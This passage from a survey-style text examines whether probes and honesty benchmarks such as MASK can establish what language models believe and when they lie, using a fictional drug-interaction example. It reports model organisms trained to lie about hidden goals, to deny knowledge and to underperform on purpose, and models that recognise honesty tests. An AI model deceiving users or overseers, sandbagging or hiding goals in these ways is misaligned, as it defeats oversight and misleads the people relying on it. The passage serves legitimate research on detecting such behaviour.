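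Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on five subjects and tested them on a sixth, to check that the probes had learned more than the peculiarities of one subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. After training on other subjects, the probes classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on these negations was only 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. They trained new probes on all the original statements and 550 labelled negations about companies. The training data now included "The earth orbits the sun", yet the new probes classified only 53 to 60 percent of the scientific negations correctly.

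Reading beliefs off these probes would have meant crediting the model with many contradictions, which may have existed only in the probes. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences, such as being true and containing no negation. More varied training data can rule out some such features but not all, because researchers can train probes only on statements they are sure are true or false, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to look up. In a medical assistant, a probe that had learned to detect common belief could misclassify a true statement about a dangerous drug interaction that few people know about.

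Later work suggests why the scores fell below 50 percent. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, cite a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth along two directions. True statements always lie on the same side along one direction, but the sides swap along the other when a statement contains a negation. Training a probe only on statements without negation doesn't separate the two directions, so the probe may rely on the one that reverses. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more accurate probe, which correctly classified 94 percent of a test set of clear truths and falsehoods using the activations in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Truth was harder to read in later layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only layers near the end of their model, which may have made their task harder.

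### Consistency as a training signal

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Researchers write many such pairs, for instance *x*⁺, "Velarin contains somatine", and *x*⁻, "Velarin doesn't contain somatine". They rescale the activations of each group to the same average and spread, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not". Then they train the probe to minimise

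L = (1/*n*) Σ [ (1 − T(*x*⁺) − T(*x*⁻))² + min(T(*x*⁺), T(*x*⁻))² ],

where the sum runs over all *n* pairs. The squared term in the first brackets is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two readings add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe to give every statement a reading of 0.5. The other term, the confidence loss, prevents this by penalising a pair in which neither reading is close to zero.

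| Reading for the statement | Reading for its negation | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the readings aren't credences. Even if the model's credence in a statement is 0.60, training pushes the probe's reading towards 0 or 1. The loss in the last row also stays the same if the probe swaps truth and falsehood, so researchers have to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true".

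Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80 percent and slightly better than that of the models' own answers. This raised the hope that a probe could find truths that are represented in a model but missing from its answers. Accuracy was lower, at 62 percent, for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the design that chatbots now use. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple statements and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. In two of the three layers they report, the average reading was above 0.96 for statements without a negation and below 0.04 for statements with one, so the probes were detecting the word "not" despite the rescaling.

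Better rescaling might fix that, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have an objection of principle. For any statement *s*,

P(*s* is true and commonly believed) + P(*s* is false or not commonly believed) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the consistency condition as well as a probe for truth can, and so can probes for many other properties. Requiring the readings to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some of these other probes, but not a probe for the opinions of a coherent person whom the model has learned to imitate, since that person's credences obey the same laws.

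It may seem natural to add a term for closure, which would penalise the probe whenever its reading for *r* fell below Adams's bound:

max(0, T(*p*) + T(*q*) − 1 − T(*r*))².

Training a probe on inferences from separate beliefs to what they jointly entail would push it towards readings that are closed under entailment, whatever the model had inferred. The coherence of those readings would then no longer be evidence about whether the model's beliefs are closed. Researchers should keep such inferences out of the training data and use them only for testing.

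### Tests on entailed statements and in different contexts

Schouten and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four small models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families. They put a premise before a conclusion, such as "December is during the winter for New York" before "In New York, days are shortest in December", and measured how the probe's reading for the conclusion changed. They described the premise as correct in some versions and incorrect in others. In the remaining versions, they scrambled the premise's letters or replaced it with an irrelevant statement.

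They trained one of their probes for the smaller Llama model on statements without any premise. Its average reading for entailed conclusions rose from 0.50 without the premise to 0.75 after it, and its average for contradicted conclusions fell from 0.50 to 0.25. The readings therefore depended on what the premises implied, but scrambled letters typically moved the reading 89 percent as far as the real premise did, and irrelevant statements 85 percent as far. Even when the supporting premise was described as incorrect, the average reading for the entailed conclusion rose to 0.61.

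Training on statements with premises improved the averages to 0.91 for entailed conclusions and 0.11 for contradicted ones, though irrelevant text had about half as much effect as the real premise. Schouten and colleagues still think that attributing beliefs to these models on the basis of current probes would misrepresent the models. They accept that the fault could lie in the probes or in the models, although they used several kinds of probe to make it less likely that the probes were at fault. In the drug example, a researcher who puts *p* and *q* in front of *r* and sees the reading rise should check whether a remark about the colour of the packaging has nearly the same effect.

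Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, are more favourable. They tested models on Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, using probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. These results give some reason to treat the probe readings as beliefs, but a researcher who has measured *p* and *q* still can't infer the reading for *r*, which they jointly entail.

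Probe readings also depend on how researchers label the training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe for each of 16 open-weight models to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it after moving statements about invented things, such as "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers", to the "true" side. Although the models hadn't changed, the retrained probe no longer marked as true up to 32.7 percent of the true statements that the original probe had. Moving well-known fictions, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, had a much smaller effect. The activations for unfamiliar inventions lay closer to those for facts, so researchers who use made-up medicines to control what a model knows should be especially careful with its probe readings.

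### Did the model draw the conclusion, or did the probe?

When a probe marks "Nobody taking Ordex should take Velarin" as true, the model may have combined the fact about the ingredient with the warning as it processed the sentence. Alternatively, its activations may have held the two facts separately, and the probe combined them. Levinstein and Herrmann make a related point with a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but those forecasts aren't what his uncle believes.

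Even a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, can combine two facts. If one activation is 1 when the painkiller contains somatine and another is 1 when the heart medicine must not be combined with somatine, the probe can compute the conclusion itself by adding them and checking whether the total is above 1.5. To rule this out, researchers can add another imaginary painkiller, Kestrine, which contains dolanide, and another heart medicine, Tavorel, which patients must not combine with dolanide.

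| | Ordex (rules out somatine) | Tavorel (rules out dolanide) |
|---|---|---|
| Velarin (contains somatine) | Dangerous | Safe |
| Kestrine (contains dolanide) | Safe | Dangerous |

If the activations hold only separate information about each medicine, a linear probe's total for a pair is one number for the painkiller plus another for the heart medicine. To classify all four pairs correctly, the probe must give both dangerous pairs a higher total than both safe pairs. This is impossible because each medicine appears once in the dangerous pairs and once in the safe pairs, so the two dangerous totals and the two safe totals have the same sum. If a linear probe gets all four right, the activations must therefore contain something the model computed about the combination.

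However, a model mixes information in many ways, so it might contain the combination without using it to judge safety. Researchers should train a second probe on an equally complicated but irrelevant question, such as whether the leaflets for the two medicines came out in the same month. If the second probe does just as well on new pairs, the first probe's success with dangerous pairs is little evidence that the model uses the combination to judge safety.

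This check matters most for flexible probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses an attention probe, which can gather information from many positions in a text, to predict the model DeepSeek-R1's answers on a multiple-choice test. The probe was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a linear probe. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28 percent, no better than chance. The paper concludes that the successful probe was reading information out of the model rather than doing extra computation. But random labels contain no information about the answers, so a probe trained on them would do badly however much it could compute. An attention probe might well combine the ingredient from one sentence with the warning from another.

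Altering the activations gives better evidence. In the larger Llama model, Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations for a premise from "true" towards "false" without changing the text. The probe's readings fell by at most about ten percentage points for conclusions that the premise entailed, and rose for conclusions that it contradicted. If the probe had simply added the premise's truth value to each reading, both would have moved in the same direction, so the opposite movements suggest that the model had computed how each conclusion related to the premise. However, the effect was small, and the premises were in the prompt, where models combine facts most easily.

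For the drug example, researchers could combine these controls by training a linear probe only on single facts, testing it on the four pairs, and comparing it with a probe for the irrelevant question. They could also push the activations for *r* towards falsehood in cases where the model warns the user. If the warning disappears, the model was relying on what the probe detects.

But these experiments wouldn't show what the model had judged when it answered the Ordex user, because the test sentence may prompt the inference. A better test would run the probe on a saved copy of the original conversation, at the end of the model's sentence saying that Velarin is fine with Ordex. If a well-tested probe classified that sentence as false, the model had probably connected the two facts by the time it finished writing it.

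### Measuring hidden knowledge

Probes can also show whether a model has information that its answers don't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal score can also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

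In one of their examples, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gave eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model Gemma was to produce them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true put it first in five, and a linear probe on Gemma's activations put it first in all eight.

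Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, collecting 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. K was on average 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best external score, with a gap of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

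The probe had an advantage over the external scores, which involved no training, because it learned from about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers. But it hadn't learned the tested facts from those questions, so the information that separated Volvo from BMW must have come from the model. The results are good evidence that models hold facts they don't express, but they don't show that models use those facts, which matters for whether hidden knowledge counts as belief.

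Gekhman and colleagues leave related facts out of their definition of knowledge, though they note that knowing Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that it is in France. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) begins to account for related facts by measuring how coherent a model's answers are across them. Answers that a model gives with perfect consistency can collapse after mild interference from the context, but they hold up better when the model's answers about related facts are more coherent.

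Researchers could also measure K for conclusions. They might ask which of five painkillers people on Ordex should avoid, use the probe to rank Velarin against the four safe ones, and repeat this for many heart medicines. If K were close to 1 for the ingredients and the warnings but only 0.5 for the conclusions, the model would have hidden knowledge of the premises but not of the conclusions. A high K for the conclusions would be harder to interpret, because the candidate answers might also prompt the model to make the inference.

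### What a reporter should report

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Their main example is an AI that protects a diamond from thieves and may understand events that its human overseers misread. They want to train a reporter, a system that answers questions about what the AI knows. But people can check the reporter's answers only in cases they understand themselves. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human would conclude.

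A hospital would have this problem if it trained a reporter on questions about medicines that its pharmacists could answer. Suppose the model learned the Ordex warning from a paper that none of the pharmacists has read. When asked about taking Velarin with Ordex, a reporter that translates the model's knowledge should reveal the danger, but one that imitates the pharmacists would say the combination is fine. The hospital could not tell from the training which kind of reporter it has.

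Even a perfect translator also needs a rule for whether the model's knowledge includes what its beliefs jointly entail (closure). The table compares a reporter that draws obvious conclusions from the model's beliefs with one that reports only judgements the model has formed. In every row, the model believes *p* and believes *q*.

| The model when it replied | Reporter that draws conclusions | Reporter that doesn't |
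|---|---|---|
| Had judged the combination dangerous | "Dangerous", as the model believed | "Dangerous", as the model believed |
| Had judged it safe, by an honest mistake | "Dangerous", which the model never believed | "Safe", which is accurate about the model but could harm the user |
| Had formed no view | "Dangerous", which the model never believed | "No view", which omits a danger the model could have seen |

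A reporter that draws conclusions from the model's beliefs is better for protecting the user, while one that gives only the model's own judgment is better for finding out whether the model lied. A single reporter can serve both purposes by giving separate answers about what the model judged and what follows from its other beliefs. After an honest mistake, the first answer would be that the model judged the combination safe, and the second would be that this judgment conflicts with what it believes about Velarin's ingredients and the Ordex warning. The user would get the warning, and nobody would mistake it for a record of what the model thought.

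Keeping the two answers apart is difficult in practice, because a reporter has to interpret the model's representations somewhat freely. A model may represent that Velarin contains somatine without separately representing that each tablet does, and it would be pedantic to deny that it believes both. But a reporter can also go too far. If it finds *p* and *q* in the model and reports *r*, it may have combined them itself, and its report doesn't show that the model had done so. Checking *r* against the facts can't expose this, because *r* is true if *p* and *q* are.

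A reporter may also mistake some other representation for the model's belief. To write a helpful reply, the model may represent what the Ordex user thinks, including that Velarin is probably safe. If the model's information sits in several parts that don't always agree, the reporter might rely only on one part that was usually right in training.

### Why feedback can't guarantee an honest reporter

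Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one natural way to train an honest reporter can fail. They describe the world, and the agent's picture of it, as networks of variables connected by cause and effect. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, such as whether the sun was shining when they have only a record of temperature, rain and wind. An agent's answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

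P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every alternative *y*′,

where *o* is everything the agent observes and P_A gives the probabilities in its own picture of the world. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, and it can be false.

The theorem assumes that

- the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and questions refer to them unambiguously;
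- the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes and makes the best possible use of its picture of the world;
- the evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess;
- the evaluator is always right in the training situations but would be wrong in some others;
- training is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training situations.

During training, the evaluator's best guess is always correct, so an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict gets every reward that an honest and capable agent gets. Training may therefore produce either one. Their answers differ only where the evaluator would be wrong, so developers can discover which one they have only in those cases, if at all. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels computer code as correct or faulty. If human engineers provide the labels, the agent may learn to find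 faults or to predict which faults an engineer would notice. The difference matters for subtle faults, which an engineer might miss.

They also prove a stronger result for evaluators that make mistakes in training. If the agent can learn the pattern in those mistakes, then, under further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator would give. For example, a hospital whose pharmacists consistently overlook one kind of drug interaction would train its reporter to overlook it too.

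When the evaluator is perfect in training, the theorem shows only that training *may* produce a dishonest agent, not how likely this is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some successful agents than others, because some strategies are easier to learn, but nobody has shown that this favours honesty. The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour. Developers who could read the model's beliefs from its activations might reward honesty directly, so the theorem is a reason to work on probes.

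Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also assumes closure, because it counts whatever probabilities the agent's picture of the world implies as the agent's beliefs, whether or not the agent has worked them out. If that picture makes *p* and *q* nearly certain, it also makes *r* very probable, so "dangerous" is the only honest answer about Velarin and Ordex. Their examples of honest mistakes are a football referee with an inaccurate linesman and one who wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes. The first has bad information and the second has a bad picture of the world, but neither fails to put together what he knows. The definition would count the tired pharmacist as dishonest because she does fail to put together what she knows.

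Friedl and colleagues say they set aside differences in reasoning ability, which makes sense for a theorem about extremely capable systems. But many current models miss conclusions whose premises they know, so we can't use the definition to judge whether the model in the drug example was honest.

Rewarding correct answers also favours a reporter that draws conclusions itself. If the pharmacists know that Velarin is dangerous with Ordex, they will reward the answer "dangerous" and mark down "the model has no view", even if the model has no view. If hospital staff want to know what the model judged, they would have to train the reporter on cases where they have independent evidence of whether the model made the inference.

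### Considering every reasonable attribution

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes a way to supervise an AI without first settling what it believes. He asks that the overseer be better informed than the AI under every reasonable method of attributing beliefs to the AI's computation.

To decide what a program believes, one could take its answers at face value or ask which beliefs would best explain them. If it plays chess, one could assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. One could also ask how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 but would have output 0 had that number not been prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. If a program answers differently in Spanish and in English, one could attribute two sets of beliefs to it, much as the view that belief is divided would.

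These methods disagree about the Ordex conversation. If we take the model at its word, it believed that the combination was safe. The method that looks at how the output depends on the facts doesn't attribute *r* either, if the model would have given the same reassurance had the combination been safe. But if we attribute whatever follows from the model's answers about ingredients and warnings in two easy steps of inference, we attribute *r*.

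Christiano's main restriction is that the method of attributing beliefs must not do the "hard work" itself, which limits closure. Two inferential steps about Velarin are hardly any work, so a method that takes them looks reasonable. But a method would be doing nearly all the work if it credited a program with every theorem that follows from its axioms. Christiano acknowledges that the limit is vague between these cases. He imagines a program that simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. The simulation determines a great deal about them, but turning positions of atoms into facts about people takes considerable effort, and it isn't clear whether the program has beliefs about Alice and Bob at all.

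To define "better informed", he introduces an observer who compares the overseer's beliefs with those attributed to the computation. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations and 𝔼₁ the overseer's. The overseer's beliefs dominate if, for every quantity *X*,

𝔼[*X* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[*X*] | Φ],

where Φ can be any suitably simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, the observer goes on trusting the overseer after learning what both sets contain. If the overseer puts the chance of harm from Velarin and Ordex at 0.90 and the beliefs attributed to the model put it at 0.10, the observer expects 0.90. Christiano calls a family of overseers ascription universal if, for every computation, it includes an overseer whose beliefs dominate all those that any reasonable method attributes to that computation. He presents the definition as preliminary, and one weakness is that it depends on the observer.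 An overseer can't be universal from the perspective of someone who knows a relevant fact that the overseer lacks.

The overseer has to know about the danger if even one reasonable method attributes *r* to the model, whether the model drew the conclusion, missed it or hid it. This is a sensible precaution for anyone responsible for the user's safety. But it would be an unfair standard for accusing the model of lying, because some reasonable method will attribute *r* to almost any model that affirms *p* and *q*, including one that has made an honest mistake.

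## Lies and honesty tests

Whether the model lied to the Ordex user depends on both what it believed and what counts as a lie. On a simple definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a definition of this kind in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, and note that people usually expect a lie to involve an intent to deceive as well. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) require that intent in *The MASK Benchmark*, where a liar must want the listener to accept the statement as true.

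The definitions give different results for an example from Smith and colleagues. A user asks Google's model Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about a virus, says the correct answer will help him make a biological weapon, and tells it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gives a wrong letter and then adds that it is deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. If it knows the right answer, it lies by the simple definition. But it can hardly intend to fool the user if it tells him about the trick, so it doesn't lie by the stricter definition. Intent matters less in the drug example, because a patient who asks for advice will act on it. A model that believed the combination was dangerous would have no innocent reason to call it safe, unless the user had asked it to write a line of dialogue.

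Neither definition covers a speaker who has no opinion about whether what she says is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that is indifferent to the truth "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying. If the model had no settled belief about the combination, its reassurance was bullshit in this sense.

Under either definition of lying, we need to know whether the model believed *r*, the claim that nobody taking Ordex should take Velarin. The table lists the verdict under each of three standards of belief.

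| Standard | The model believed *r* if | Verdict on the Velarin reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit belief only | It had *r* stored, or would have reported *r* directly | A lie only if there is evidence of *r* itself; believing *p* and *q* isn't enough |
| Closure under obvious inference | It believed *p* and *q*, and the step to *r* is obvious to it | A lie, even if the model never connected the two facts |
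| Belief available in this context | It had *r* available when it answered the Ordex user | A lie if it had connected the facts or recalled the danger by then; otherwise not |

The explicit and contextual standards usually agree, but they can differ when someone has stored a belief and can't recall it. A pharmacist with a long queue at the counter might forget that she once memorised that Velarin and Ordex don't mix, and tell a customer they are safe to take together. By the explicit standard, she has said something she believes to be false. Hardly anyone would call that lying, which is a good reason to prefer the contextual standard when judging whether somebody lied.

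### How MASK decides what a model believes

MASK is an honesty test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its 1,500 examples each concern a statement with a known answer, such as whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo. An example about Velarin would work like this:

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which makes honesty conflict with some other aim. Its instructions might say that it works for the maker of Velarin and mustn't lose customers. A user on Ordex then asks whether Velarin is fine.
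2. Without any pressure, they ask the model three separate times whether people on Ordex should avoid Velarin. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief".
3. If the three answers agree and the statement is a yes-or-no matter, they ask two indirect questions, such as whether a doctor could safely prescribe both medicines. An answer that conflicts with the others again means "no belief".
4. Another language model works out what the tested model said about the statement under pressure and what it said in the neutral conversations. If the two differ, the result is a lie, and if they match, it is an honest answer. An evasive reply is neither.

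Ren and colleagues checked the procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies, using follow-up questions designed to remove the pressure, and its admissions and denials matched the test's results in 83.6 percent of cases. In the drug example, though, an admission would be ambiguous. A model that had made an honest mistake might connect Velarin with the warning only when asked to review its reply, and then truthfully say that the reply was wrong.

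MASK requires some consistency in a model's answers before it counts a statement as a lie. Suppose the model says three times that people on Ordex should avoid Velarin, but then says that a doctor could safely prescribe both. MASK would then record no belief, so nothing the model says under pressure about the combination could count as a lie. This consistency requirement resembles belief⁺, the strict standard that Fierro and colleagues proposed. But MASK does not require logical omniscience, because it checks only two related answers and never infers a belief in *r* from the model's beliefs in *p* and *q*.

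This caution makes sense when deciding whether to accuse a model of lying, but it distorts the overall score. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* explains that examples with no consistent belief stay in the total and count as "not a lie". The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can improve it by contradicting itself. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *MASK*, acknowledges this and reports that models evade or lack a belief in roughly 25 to 35 percent of cases. *Smarter Models Lie Less* argues that the leaderboard should instead rank models by how often they are honest.

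A very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, lied in 13.1 percent of examples and was honest in 13.9 percent. In the other 73 percent, it evaded the question or had no belief. Its honesty score, which is the share of examples in which it did not lie, was therefore 86.9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest in 47.6 percent of examples but lied in 26.6 percent, so it scored only 73.4 percent. The ranking reverses if we count only the examples in which a model either lied or was honest, since Llama lied in 49 percent of these and Claude in 36 percent.

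In about a quarter of the examples, the pressure prompt states the relevant facts, and the researchers ask no belief questions and assume that the model believes what it has just read. If such a prompt gave Velarin's ingredients and the Ordex warning and then asked about the combination, the researchers would have to decide whether a model that has read the premises also believes the conclusion.

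### Old and new scores

In the original results from early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Repeating each pressure prompt ten times, and counting a single lie as a failure, raised Claude's figure to 42.1 percent. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores, partly because small models more often had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues removed those cases, the link between computing power and lying weakened, and it disappeared in the version with ten attempts.

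The best models now do much better. The top score on the leaderboard, which uses 500 examples that Scale Labs keeps private, is about 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 percent when it reasons before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82 percent with reasoning and 72 percent without. But *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models and found that most still fitted the old pattern, in which more computing power goes with more lying. Two were far more honest than that pattern predicts.

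Some of the progress may come from models recognising the test. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the instructions from MASK's pressure prompts and asked whether such instructions were likely in real use. The larger, newer models mostly answered that they were unlikely. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer.

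A model that recognises a prompt as fiction can also look less honest than it is. In one example, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene that describes the agent's rigid posture and in which the agent assures the President that the documents are safe. MASK would score this reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation, and a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying to her readers.

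### A thousand false statements

The choice of standard can greatly change a model's lie rate. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 cases like the Velarin reply, each with a different pair of medicines. Every pair is dangerous, and in every case the model says under pressure that it is safe. The model also affirms both premises when asked about each separately. When asked neutrally about the combination, it says the pair is dangerous in 600 cases, says it is safe in 250, and wavers in 150.

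If the step from the premises to the conclusion is obvious to the model, all 1,000 statements count as lies under closure. Under the explicit standard, if we take the neutral answers at face value, 600 are lies, 250 are honest errors, and the other 150 are cases where the model had no settled belief.

The contextual standard needs further evidence, because a neutral question may prompt an inference that the model didn't make under pressure. Suppose the researchers establish that, under pressure, the model connected the two facts in 450 of the 600 cases and sincerely judged the pair safe in the other 150. If the classification of the remaining 400 cases doesn't change, there are 450 lies and 400 honest errors.

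| Rule | Lies | Honest errors | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure under obvious inference | 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit belief only | 600 (60%) | 250 (25%) | 150 (15%) |
| Belief available in this context | 450 (45%) | 400 (40%) | 150 (15%) |
| MASK-style, indirect questions reword the conclusion | 600 (60%) | 250 (25%) | 150 (15%) |
| MASK-style, indirect questions ask about the premises | 600 (60%) | 0 | 400 (40%) |

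The last two rows differ only in the indirect questions. If these reword the conclusion and the model answers them consistently, a MASK-style rule gives the same results as the explicit standard. But the researchers might reasonably ask about the two premises instead. The model affirms the premises every time, so its answers conflict in the 250 cases where it denies the conclusion. The rule then records no belief in those cases, and the results show no honest errors.

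The honesty score is 40 percent either way. But if the researchers leave out cases where the model has no belief, the lie rate is 71 percent with the reworded questions (600 of 850) and 100 percent with the premises (600 of 600). The model sincerely denied the danger in at least a quarter of the cases, yet a reader who saw only the second figure would conclude that it never makes honest mistakes about drug interactions.

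The labels also affect a lie detector's score. A detector that flags exactly those 600 statements makes no errors by the explicit standard, but misses 40 percent of the lies by closure. A detector that flagged every false statement would get a perfect score by closure, even though it couldn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

### Belief in the context of the lie

MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in another conversation, so it works only if the pressure doesn't change what the model believes. The designers therefore exclude prompts that claim to offer new evidence. But a prompt can change beliefs without offering evidence, as when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. In the drug example, instructions that introduce the model as the assistant for "new, gentler Velarin" might lead it to conclude that the manufacturer has removed the somatine. It would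 then no longer believe *p* in that conversation, and its reassurance would be sincere.

Smith and colleagues think that researchers can often find out what a model believes by asking it the same question in several wordings, unless it is keeping up a lie. In that case, researchers have to rely on its behaviour in other contexts, where its beliefs may be different.

Cooney and colleagues hold that a model lies only if, in the same context, it believes the opposite of what it says, whereas some earlier studies accept a contrary belief that the model has in any context. They applied this requirement to seven families of existing model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. An organism trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex. They found only limited evidence that the organisms believed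 the opposite of what they said.

They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models. For each, they wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour and generated about 2,000 questions. They recorded the original model's reasoning and answers under those instructions and used GPT-5.5 to tidy them up. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited text without the instructions. One type of organism treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics.

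The organism used its hidden belief in a translation task. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. Asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and replied that it had no information. On other tasks outside their training in which gender mattered only indirectly, the organisms based on Qwen 3.6 assumed the intended gender 78 percent of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so 60 percent of the time. An earlier organism, which other researchers had trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time.

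To write "allée", the organism has to combine the user's gender with a rule of French grammar. Cooney and colleagues therefore treat a conclusion the model draws as evidence that it believes the premise. A missing ending would be much weaker evidence against the belief, since a model can have a belief and fail to use it. Cooney and colleagues don't expect even a good organism to pass every time. A similar test for *r* would be to have the model pack a medicine bag for a traveller on Ordex. If it regularly chose Velarin for other travellers but a different painkiller for this one, *r* would probably be guiding its choice.

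Such a test shows only that the belief is active during that task. To show that it was also present during the lie, Cooney and colleagues kept only the denials in which the model's chain of thought revealed the belief. But proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build their tests only from lies that some method can expose.

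They then tested four lie detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.50. On lies that models told because of their instructions, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained organisms, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

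### Three conditions for belief and a hidden goal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer a broader test for belief. They say that a model believes a statement in a given context if it meets any of these conditions:

- the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it;
- the context contains pressure to deny the statement, but the model would very probably affirm it if researchers removed the pressure and changed as little else as possible;
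- the model did well on training text that it could predict well only by taking the statement to be true.

These conditions don't settle whether believing *p* and *q* is enough for believing *r*. If the user pastes both leaflets into the conversation, the evidence for *r* is clear only if evidence that takes two steps to interpret can count as clear. If the leaflets appear separately in the training text, a model can predict both without connecting them, so the last condition supports only belief in *p* and *q*. Removing the pressure could show that the model accepts *r*, although the new conversation might again prompt the model to infer it.

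Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight organisms, including seven of the types that Cooney and colleagues had trained. Each organism denied having particular hidden goals, only some of which it had. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, was between 90 and 99.7 percent on five of the organisms. Using the model's word probabilities to measure how inclined it was to admit or deny having answered untruthfully worked about as well overall. So lies by trained organisms can be detected, even if the earlier detectors mostly missed them.

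The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms at mathematics, scoring 63 percent. It scored 93 percent when the conversation included an example of the organism's hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder, the model may not believe it has the goal. If so, its denial is more like the pharmacist's mistake than a lie.

They trained the remaining organism to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who wanted to rent computer chips, and to deny doing so. It behaved like the original model with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94 percent of its false denials to business customers and 2 percent of honest ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues say the character the model adopts with free users might be said to believe it has no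 hidden goal.

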